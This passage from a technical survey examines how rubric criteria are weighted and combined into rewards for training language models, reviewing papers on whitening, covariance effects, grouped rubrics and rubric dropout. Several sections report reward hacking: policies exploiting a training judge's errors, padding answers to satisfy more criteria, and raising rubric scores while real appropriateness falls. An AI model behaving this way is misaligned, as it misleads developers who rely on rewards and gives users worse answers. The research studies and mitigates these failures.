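where $\mu$ now lists each criterion's average advantage for the better response and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but finding $\mu$ requires labels. Shen and colleagues instead use $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This is called whitening: it converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance and then weights those equally.

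Whitening discounts overlap only partly. If $n$ criteria have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and none with the rest, each receives a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$, so the whole group has a weight of about $\sqrt{n}$ when $\rho$ is close to 1. Four near-copies of a thoroughness criterion would together count twice as much as accuracy. The thorough wrong answer would still outscore the terse correct one, 0.67 to 0.33, though by less than before. Accuracy's correlation with the total would rise from 0.24 to 0.45, the same value it would have if all five criteria were unrelated. Using $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ as the weights would count the four near-copies as one criterion, but the two answers would then tie.

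The table gives the accuracy of two judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Rubric written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 63.5% |
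| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 64.8% |

A poor rubric gave worse results than no rubric. With GPT-4o, most of the improvement came from the criteria themselves, and whitening added 3.3 points over equal weights. Whitening beat weights from a language model by 0.9 points, or about three of the 350 pairs. The method also depended heavily on the sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, with none from Gemini, accuracy with whitened weights fell to 62.3%.

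The improved rewards also produced better policies. On the BiGGen Bench benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.9% before training, 81.3% after training with RRD and equal weights, and 82.8% with whitened weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding scores were 67.0%, 68.6% and 71.1%.

In the theoretical bound, $\Sigma$ describes noise, but Shen and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled scores, whose correlations reflect both shared errors and real correlation between qualities. Whitening can therefore reduce the weight of two essential criteria just because competent responses usually satisfy both.

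### Weights based on importance or entropy

Yang and colleagues estimate the importance of criteria directly. They ask a language model which of two criteria is more important for a given prompt, because assigning weights to a whole rubric would require it to consider every criterion at once. They ask in both orders and count one criterion as more important only if the two answers agree. In a matrix, they record a fixed ratio, such as 2, for each such pair, and 1 for a tie. The weights are the entries of the matrix's principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example because the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, it compares every pair again.

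Yang and colleagues tested several weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for each method. Accuracy at choosing the better response averaged 73.0% with equal weights, 73.2% with weights assigned all at once, 74.7% with whitened weights, and 75.7% with weights from pairwise comparisons. The researchers selected the fixed ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may explain part of the pairwise method's one-point lead over whitening.

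In reinforcement learning, pairwise weighting had a larger advantage for a weaker policy. A 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights, 20.4% with whitened weights and 23.5% with pairwise weights. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.1% to 43.7%, 45.8% and 46.4%, respectively. For a rubric of $K$ criteria, pairwise weighting needs $K(K-1)$ requests per round of comparisons, or 870 for thirty criteria, but it can reuse the weights for every response to the same prompt.

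These weights don't discount overlap directly. When two criteria overlap, the language model outputs a tie, which gives them equal weight. In the five-criterion rubric, a ratio of 2 would give accuracy twice the weight of each thoroughness criterion, so the thorough wrong answer would again score 0.67 against 0.33. The ratio would have to exceed 4 to reverse the order. Combining importance with a discount for overlap seems an obvious next step, since accuracy at double weight would outweigh the four near-copies if they counted as one criterion.

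Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, use the spread of a criterion's scores as a sign of its reliability. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, $H_i$, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often it favored the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. They therefore set the weights to

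$$w_i = \frac{e^{-H_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

On a five-point scale, a rule whose ratings were spread equally across all five points would have an entropy of 1.61. A rule with the same rating 90% of the time and the rest split evenly among the other four would have an entropy of 0.46 and receive about 1.8 times the weight of the first rule.

A multi-attribute reward model scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench with these weights, compared with 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights chosen by a small network. By far the largest gain over equal weights was on Do Not Answer, from 79.4% to 91.9%. A general preference for refusing would also raise that score, but accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming rose too, from 70.4% to 72.4%.

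Low entropy can't be a general measure of usefulness. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, although it can never help choose between two responses. A yes-or-no rule that passes only the better response in every pair has the highest possible entropy. Li and colleagues prove that if a rule doesn't rate better responses higher, and its weight starts near zero, the weight will also be near zero after training. But the proof relies on the rule being uninformative, which high entropy doesn't imply. Low entropy may still indicate usefulness for safety rules, because most responses comply with them and the rare violations are decisive. Entropy also doesn't measure overlap between rules, so two copies of a rule have the same entropy and both keep their full weight.

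### Groups of criteria that must all hold

All of these methods still add up separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead proposes protocol-level rubrics, which divide the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria. For medical advice, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next.

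Suppose accuracy and two of the thoroughness criteria form one group, with a weight of 0.6, and the other two form a second, with a weight of 0.4. The thorough wrong answer now scores 0.4, and correcting it adds 0.6 instead of 0.2. The terse correct answer scores zero because it meets only one criterion in the first group. Grouping therefore makes it harder to make up for inaccuracy with points from other criteria, but accuracy alone still isn't enough for a good score.

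The incentive to improve a criterion now depends on the rest of its group. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the effect of a small increase in $p_i$ on the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \alpha_{\text{group}} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose the policy is accurate 30% of the time and meets each thoroughness criterion 90% of the time. The factor for accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.9^2 = 0.49$, and for each thoroughness criterion in its group it is $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.16$. With the plain sum, both were 0.2. The grouped reward thus favors work on the weakest criterion.

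Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all credit for the group regardless of what else the response contains. A negative criterion in a sum can't guarantee that, because a response can offset the deduction with points from other criteria. When the researchers added the needless high-risk test to the 300 clinical answers, the protocol-level reward fell by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed and had no credit left to lose.

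The table compares 4-billion-parameter models trained with different rewards on medical prompts. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score that training aimed to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practicing clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. A language model graded the responses on both sets of criteria.

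| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
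| Protocol-level rubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Protocol-level rubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only how the criteria were turned into a reward recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers and different weights didn't help much. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to be essential, since partial credit within groups and a single overall rating worked about as well. With a single group, all the responses in about two thirds of the sets got the same reward, so those sets produced no learning signal, which probably explains the lower coverage.

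In science, the wording of the criteria mattered more than how they were scored. Rewriting the rubric at the protocol level recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while grouping the original criteria or giving one overall rating recovered at most 3.2.

The comparison changes the judging as well as the arithmetic. In the grouped versions, the judge returns one verdict for a whole group of criteria, so it may evaluate the response differently than when it judges each criterion separately. Multiplying the separate verdicts would be a cleaner test, but it would compound the judge's errors, whereas adding them tends to average errors out. If a judge recognized each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, a response that met all five criteria in a group would get credit only 77% of the time.

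None of the trained models in the table came close to the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes much of the remaining loss to the fact that group scores are still added, which lets a response offset a failure in one group with a high score in another. Four groups allow three independent trade-offs between groups, compared with the dozens possible among the criteria of a long rubric. The protocol-level policy also wrote answers averaging about 9,800 characters, over three times the untrained model's length, so training still rewarded extra material.

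### Qualities that the evaluation leaves out

Economists studied a similar problem in the design of pay long before language models. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend less time on curiosity or kindness, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when workers divide their effort among several tasks, incentives on the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the others. Their model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

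Developers can weaken a policy's incentives by increasing the penalty for moving away from its starting version. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a strong enough penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines pay based on a measure other than the employer's actual goal. Such pay generally fails to produce the best possible effort, even if the worker doesn't mind risk, and the size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the goal. A noisy measure can therefore be better than a precise one that rewards the wrong actions.

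Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. They prove that qualities missing from the evaluation receive too little effort under four assumptions:

- A response has at least two qualities.
- The evaluation captures fewer qualities than the response has.
- The system's behavior responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.

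The proof also relies on a more specific model of behavior. Each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and the system acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the quality's true importance to the developer, and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, which is zero if the evaluation omits it. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, rather than the developer's real goal, drives behavior. Wang and Huang call the ratio $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$ the distortion index.

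Every omitted quality has an index of $1-\lambda$, and every evaluated quality has a higher one. If effort on an omitted quality stayed at its ideal level, the system would put more than the ideal effort into the evaluated qualities, because they have gained weight relative to the omitted one. The total would then exceed the available effort. Effort on the omitted quality must therefore fall below its ideal level, provided the ideal division gives every quality some effort.

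Suppose accuracy, thoroughness and honesty about uncertainty are equally important, each with $w_i = 1$. The five-criterion rubric gives accuracy a reward weight of 1 and thoroughness 4, and omits honesty. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5 and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, so that effort is best divided in proportion to $\tilde{w}_i^2$.

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
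|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.0 | 13% | 33% |
| Thoroughness | 4 | 2.5 | 83% | 33% |
| Honesty about uncertainty | 0 | 0.5 | 3% | 33% |

Accuracy receives far too little effort here, even though its index is exactly 1, which Wang and Huang treat as the boundary between too much and too little. When total effort is fixed, whether a quality receives too much or too little depends only on how its index compares with the others. The main proof doesn't depend on this boundary, but a developer who used the index to look for neglected qualities could miss one.

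The model also excludes effort that improves two qualities at once. For instance, checking a calculation might improve both accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links reduce the neglect of omitted qualities, but argue that some neglect remains as long as the links are imperfect.

They add a fifth assumption and argue that the problem grows when a system can use more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the system has to combine them correctly. If every pair mattered, ten tools would add 55 qualities and a hundred would add 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero.

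The proof concerns missing criteria, not overlapping ones. In the model, overlap's only effect is to inflate a reward weight, as it does for thoroughness in the table, and a developer can correct that by changing the weights. If the evaluation covers every quality and the reward weights are proportional to the true weights, the model predicts no distortion, however many criteria there are.

This also means that in Wang and Huang's own model, where the developer's goal is a weighted sum, a single score is enough if it controls the right direction of quality. Their argument that it leaves all the other directions uncontrolled is therefore too strong. The $K-1$ free exchanges do harm when the weights are wrong, when the rubric omits something important, or when the developer's real goal isn't a sum, for example because thoroughness is worth little unless the answer's conclusion is correct.

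## How training on the combined score trades criteria against one another

A weighted sum of $K$ criteria allows $K-1$ independent ways to trade one criterion for another without changing the reward, but training doesn't use them all equally. Which criteria rise and which fall depends on how their scores vary together in the policy's own responses. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a formula for this and compare it with the results of training language models on several rewards.

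### The covariance law

Take a single prompt. The policy gives each response $y$ a probability $p(y)$, and the response has a total score $s(y)$. In an idealized training step, the new policy maximizes the expected total minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, divided by a step size $\eta$. The best new policy multiplies each probability by an exponential and rescales:

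$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, so the new probability is about $p(y)\,[1 + \eta(s(y) - \bar s)]$, where $\bar s$ is the average total. Multiplying by $r_i(y)$, the response's score on criterion $i$, and adding up over all responses gives the change in the criterion's average score:

$$\Delta \bar r_i \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_i(y)\,(s(y) - \bar s) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_i, s)$$

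A criterion therefore improves if responses with a higher total also tend to do better on it, and gets worse if they tend to do worse. With many prompts, the covariance is an average over prompts. The derivation works for any quality, including one the rubric omits.

Suppose the policy gives only two answers to a prompt, the thorough wrong one that scores 0.8 and the terse correct one that scores 0.2. Each exact step adds $0.6\eta$ to the log-odds of the wrong answer. If $\eta$ is 1 and the wrong answer starts at 10% probability, it reaches 55% after four steps and 98% after ten.

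The derivation assumes that training can change each response's probability separately, but in a real network these probabilities depend on shared parameters. Optimizers such as GRPO also use clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if the part of the update that clipping removes is small enough.

### Weights that let every criterion improve

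For a weighted sum, the covariance with the total splits into one term per criterion:

$$\text{Cov}(r_i, s) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

Suppose accuracy, clarity and brevity each have a variance of 0.04. Accuracy has a covariance of −0.03 with each of the other two, perhaps because careful answers are long and technical. Clarity and brevity have a covariance of 0.02. At equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the total is $(0.04 - 0.03 - 0.03)/3 = -0.0067$, so training on the total lowers accuracy. If accuracy's weight is 0.5 and the other two are 0.25 each, the covariance is $0.02 - 0.0075 - 0.0075 = 0.005$, so training raises accuracy.

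| Weight of accuracy | Weight of each other criterion | Accuracy's covariance with the total | Covariance of clarity, and of brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.0067 | +0.0100 |
| 0.46 | 0.27 | +0.0022 | +0.0024 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.0050 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.0120 | −0.0060 |

All three criteria improve when accuracy has a weight between 0.43 and 0.50, even though accuracy has a correlation of −0.75 with each of the others. Weights that improve every criterion nearly always exist. The non-negative weights, summing to 1, that minimize the variance of the total will do this unless the minimum variance is zero. If a criterion's covariance with the total were below that minimum, moving a little weight to it would reduce the variance further, which is impossible. Every criterion's covariance with the total is therefore at least as large as the minimum variance, and so positive whenever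 that variance is.

The exception is when the total never varies. For example, if accuracy and brevity always added up to 1, one could rise only when the other fell. Otherwise, negative correlations don't force a loss in a single small step, although the safe weights may give slow progress. The safe weights also change during training, because the covariances depend on the responses the policy currently writes, as in the self-confirming traps.

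### From overlapping heads to training

With linear heads, the covariance of two scores is $w_i^\top C\, w_j$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden vector $h$ over the policy's responses. The law becomes

$$\Delta \bar r_i \approx \eta\, w_i^\top C \sum_j \alpha_j w_j$$

If $h$ varied equally and independently in every direction, $C$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and only the overlaps between the heads would matter. Otherwise, the angle between two heads may not show whether their scores vary together. Suppose each coordinate of $h$ has a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is −0.03. The accuracy head $(1, 0)$ and the brevity head $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, yet their scores have a covariance of −0.03. The clarity head $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the accuracy head, but their scores have a covariance of $0.6 \times 0.04 - 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0$.

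When there are more criteria than dimensions, raising one score can still force another down. Three heads 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so the total of their scores is fixed, whatever $C$ is, and no weights can raise all three. This arrangement has the least total overlap. The accuracy, brevity and clarity heads overlap more, but no positively weighted sum of them is zero, so some choice of weights improves all three scores.

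Linearly independent heads can never cancel in this way. When $K$ exceeds $m$, the heads can't all be independent, so cancellation is possible but not certain. Two heads that point in exactly opposite directions cancel however wide the hidden vector is. Cancellation can't occur when every pair of heads has a positive cosine, as was true of all the quality directions that Nadaf measured.

### Accuracy falls while clarity and conciseness rise

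Lu and Jiang trained models on math problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They compared nine existing ways of combining the rewards, from equal weights to methods that adjust the weights or combine separate gradients, with their own method, COVER. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved.

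On the MATH-500 test, 19 of 30 runs across three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with equal weights, accuracy dropped from about 0.50 to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone gave a final accuracy of 0.535, only 0.059 below its peak, so most of the drop came from adding the other two rewards. With only three criteria, a shortage of dimensions in a network of this size is unlikely to be the cause.

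The covariance law doesn't explain the drop either, because accuracy's covariance with the total was almost never negative on the training prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only a single step, but a positive covariance at every step should produce a rise at every step. The cause must be something the derivation leaves out, such as large steps, shared parameters, or differences between training and test problems. The law fit the results better on an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting level.

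Eighteen of the 19 cases occurred in the two Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, but equal weights still caused interference and one method failed to learn at all. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy fell in all five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base.

Lu and Jiang's explanation uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

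$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

Here $V$ is the expected total, $\nabla V$ its gradient and $V^*$ its best possible value. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can't vanish until the policy reaches the best total, so training won't stall at a poor one. The paper's formula for $\mu$ increases with $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy already gives the best response. This ratio is about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% and 1 when $p$ is 50%. A model that often writes short, clear, correct solutions would have a strong gradient toward them, while a weaker one might converge on solutions that are only short and clear. The idea is plausible, but the condition concerns the total, which can keep rising while accuracy falls. The condition also can't be sufficient to prevent interference, because equal weights caused interference even in the favorable model.

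COVER tracks a running average of each objective's covariance with the policy update and raises the objective's weight while the average is below a target. With the highest target tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended at an accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for equal weights, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy's covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, to 74% of the total. A fixed schedule that steadily raised accuracy's weight might have worked just as well.

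COVER didn't help with news summaries, which shrank from 44 tokens to about four during training. Their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054 while their faithfulness to it rose. A four-token summary contains little that could be false, so these two rewards do seem to conflict.

### Length before correctness

The easiest criterion often improves first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems with equal rewards for a correct answer and for using at most 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell and recovered only later.

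Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed a 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. GRPO's arithmetic may partly explain this small effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight mattered just as little with GDPO, which applies the weights after standardizing.

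Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and the covariance law suggests why. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $l$ be 1 for a short one. The conditional length reward is $cl$, and

$$\text{Cov}(c,\, cl) = P(c = 1,\ l = 1)\,\big(1 - P(c = 1)\big)$$

This is never negative, so to first order the conditional reward can't lower correctness, whatever its weight. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

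| Reward and optimizer | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate length reward, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate length reward, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Accuracy rose with the conditional reward, but so did the number of long answers. Accuracy and brevity therefore conflict to some extent, since hard problems take space to solve. The rest of the conflict depended on how the rewards were combined, because the model in the last row did better than the untrained model in both columns.

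GDPO standardizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. Suppose a group has two responses scored on two criteria, and one response meets neither. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both, because it divides by the spread of the totals. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. With equal weights, GDPO does not distinguish between three responses that each meet exactly one of two criteria, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. Each response's two standardized rewards are exact opposites in that case, so they add to zero.

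### Criteria that every response meets or fails

If all the responses in a group meet a criterion, or all fail it, the criterion adds the same amount to every total and has no effect on the advantages. *RuACT* (2026) found this for 61% of criteria while training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. That 61% consists of 36% that every response in the group met and 25% that every response failed.

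A criterion that nearly every response meets is also easy to erode. If 99% of responses meet it, its variance, which is the term that protects it in the covariance law, is only 0.0099. A correlation of about −0.2 with an equally weighted criterion that half of the responses meet would cancel that term. With ten such criteria, a correlation of −0.02 with each would be enough, provided nothing else in the total correlates positively with the first criterion. A longer list can therefore endanger a criterion through many weak conflicts, even when there is no shortage of dimensions.

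Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, tried to direct training toward criteria on which responses still differ. Their method, POW3R, computes the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts and compares it with the average for the criterion's category, such as truthfulness or completeness. In the next pass through the data, a criterion whose verdicts vary more than average can rise to as much as 1.5 times its original weight, and one whose verdicts vary less can fall to as little as 0.67 times. Each category's total weight stays fixed.

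In models that had not yet trained on the rubrics, 45% to 51% of the weight within categories belonged to criteria whose scores did not vary. Moving some of this weight to other criteria widened the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. A wider spread alone has no effect in GRPO, which divides by the spread, so POW3R can help only by changing the relative influence of the criteria that do vary.

POW3R helped in Tyagi and colleagues' tests. On difficult HealthBench prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.6% after training on a plain weighted sum, 30.5% with equal weight for each category, and 32.7% with POW3R. On a set of image questions, POW3R reached the same validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. These results suggest that fixed weights slow learning, but they don't show that one criterion was harming another.

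### Random subsets and judge error

*Rubric Dropout* describes a simpler intervention that removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so they remain comparable. On average, dropout only shrinks the gap between each response's reward and the group average, before GRPO standardizes it. Under the covariance law, the average direction of training should therefore be roughly the same with or without dropout.

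A lead that comes entirely from one criterion is noisier than an equal lead spread across several. At a rate of 50%, its standard deviation is half the full lead, compared with 16% of the lead when ten criteria contribute equally. Training might therefore reinforce broad improvements more reliably than tricks that satisfy one criterion, though the researchers call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

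To compare the methods, suppose that in a group of 16 responses, 8 meet criterion A, 15 meet B, and all 16 meet C. The criteria have equal weights and belong to one category. The last column gives the effect of meeting B on a response's advantage, relative to the effect of meeting A.

| Method | What it changes | Effect of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | nothing | 1 |
| GDPO, applied to each criterion | divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation | 2.1 |
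| POW3R, if the pass rates stay the same | gives more weight to criteria that divide the responses | 0.66 |
| Rubric dropout | scores a new random subset at each step | 1 if both remain |

GDPO and POW3R shift influence between criteria in opposite directions, yet both have improved on plain GRPO in their own tests. GDPO increases the penalty for missing a criterion that nearly every response meets, while POW3R gives more weight to criteria that the policy meets about half the time.

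To find out how much of the gain in reward was real, the dropout researchers used two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a benchmark outside the training data. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions. The policy had evidently learned to exploit the training judge's errors, which almost always favored the policy.

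With 50% dropout, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science than without dropout. The peaks barely changed, so dropout mainly reduced the later decline. At 60%, dropout did slightly worse than no dropout. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together improved the results further. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only an eighth of the time, so the policy usually still earns a reward for meeting that requirement.

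POW3R did worse than the plain sum in this medical test, averaging 27.0% against 28.2%, but *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found it 0.9 points better than plain GRPO. These results are compatible if POW3R speeds up learning of whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. The dropout experiments used one run per condition, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

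Judge error alone can cause rubric hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced it by giving judges known biases. But a better judge doesn't always prevent it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a medical policy trained with a strong judge. Frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The paper attributes the reversal to failures that the rubric didn't mention.

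*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar reversal mainly to adding the scores. After training on a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In a repeat of the medical training, run to track the decline, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

### A rising total with a falling part

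In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) broke down the total score to look for qualities that training sacrifices. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and sorted the rubric criteria into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated.

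They then applied Cholesky whitening, which puts the groups in a fixed order and subtracts from each score the value predicted by a linear regression on the earlier groups. Suppose style has a correlation of 0.8 with instruction following, the only earlier group. If instruction following rises by one standard deviation and style by 0.2, the whitened style score changes by $(0.2 - 0.8)/0.6 = -1$. In the experiment, the whitened scores for style and factual reliability both fell clearly.

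As the example shows, a whitened score can fall while the quality itself improves, if the improvement is smaller than past correlations would predict. Stronger evidence came from the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the communication style weight. Their original scores declined steadily as the policy padded its answers with redundant points to satisfy more criteria. Xia and colleagues call this intra-rubric reward divergence.

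The groups whose scores rose had much more weight than those whose scores stagnated or fell. The remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), resembles GDPO but works on groups of criteria. It standardizes each group's score across the responses to a prompt, averages these scores with equal weights, and standardizes the average. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600 for Arena-Hard (chat), ResearchQA and GPQA Diamond (science), and HealthBench (medicine).

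| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Rubric dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The total rubric reward rose at almost the same rate with FRDA as with the weighted sum, so the policy could reach the same total with a better mix of qualities. This suggests that unequal weights were a main cause of the conflict between criteria. FRDA also had little advantage over dropout in medicine, where the groups already had the most balanced weights. Some of the conflict may be real, since average response length still grew with FRDA, from 3,279 to 4,496 between steps 400 and 600, compared with 3,744 to 5,180 for the weighted sum. The study doesn't separate these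 causes from errors by the training judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which may have given padded answers too much credit.

Equal weights without standardization did worse than the original sum on Arena-Hard, at 64.8. The score of a group with one yes-or-no criterion can have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of ten independent yes-or-no criteria has a standard deviation of at most 0.16. A plain average of the two groups therefore gives the one-criterion group about three times the influence of the ten-criterion group.

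Balancing the groups can't restore a quality that the rubric leaves out. For chat, Xia and colleagues added the score of a reward model trained on overall preferences, after removing the part that the rubric scores could predict. They called this Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), and it scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard. Adding the preference score as another FRDA group, without whitening, gave 78.1. The preference score alone gave 77.1, almost ten points more than the weighted rubric. The rubric's total therefore left out much of what Arena-Hard rewards.
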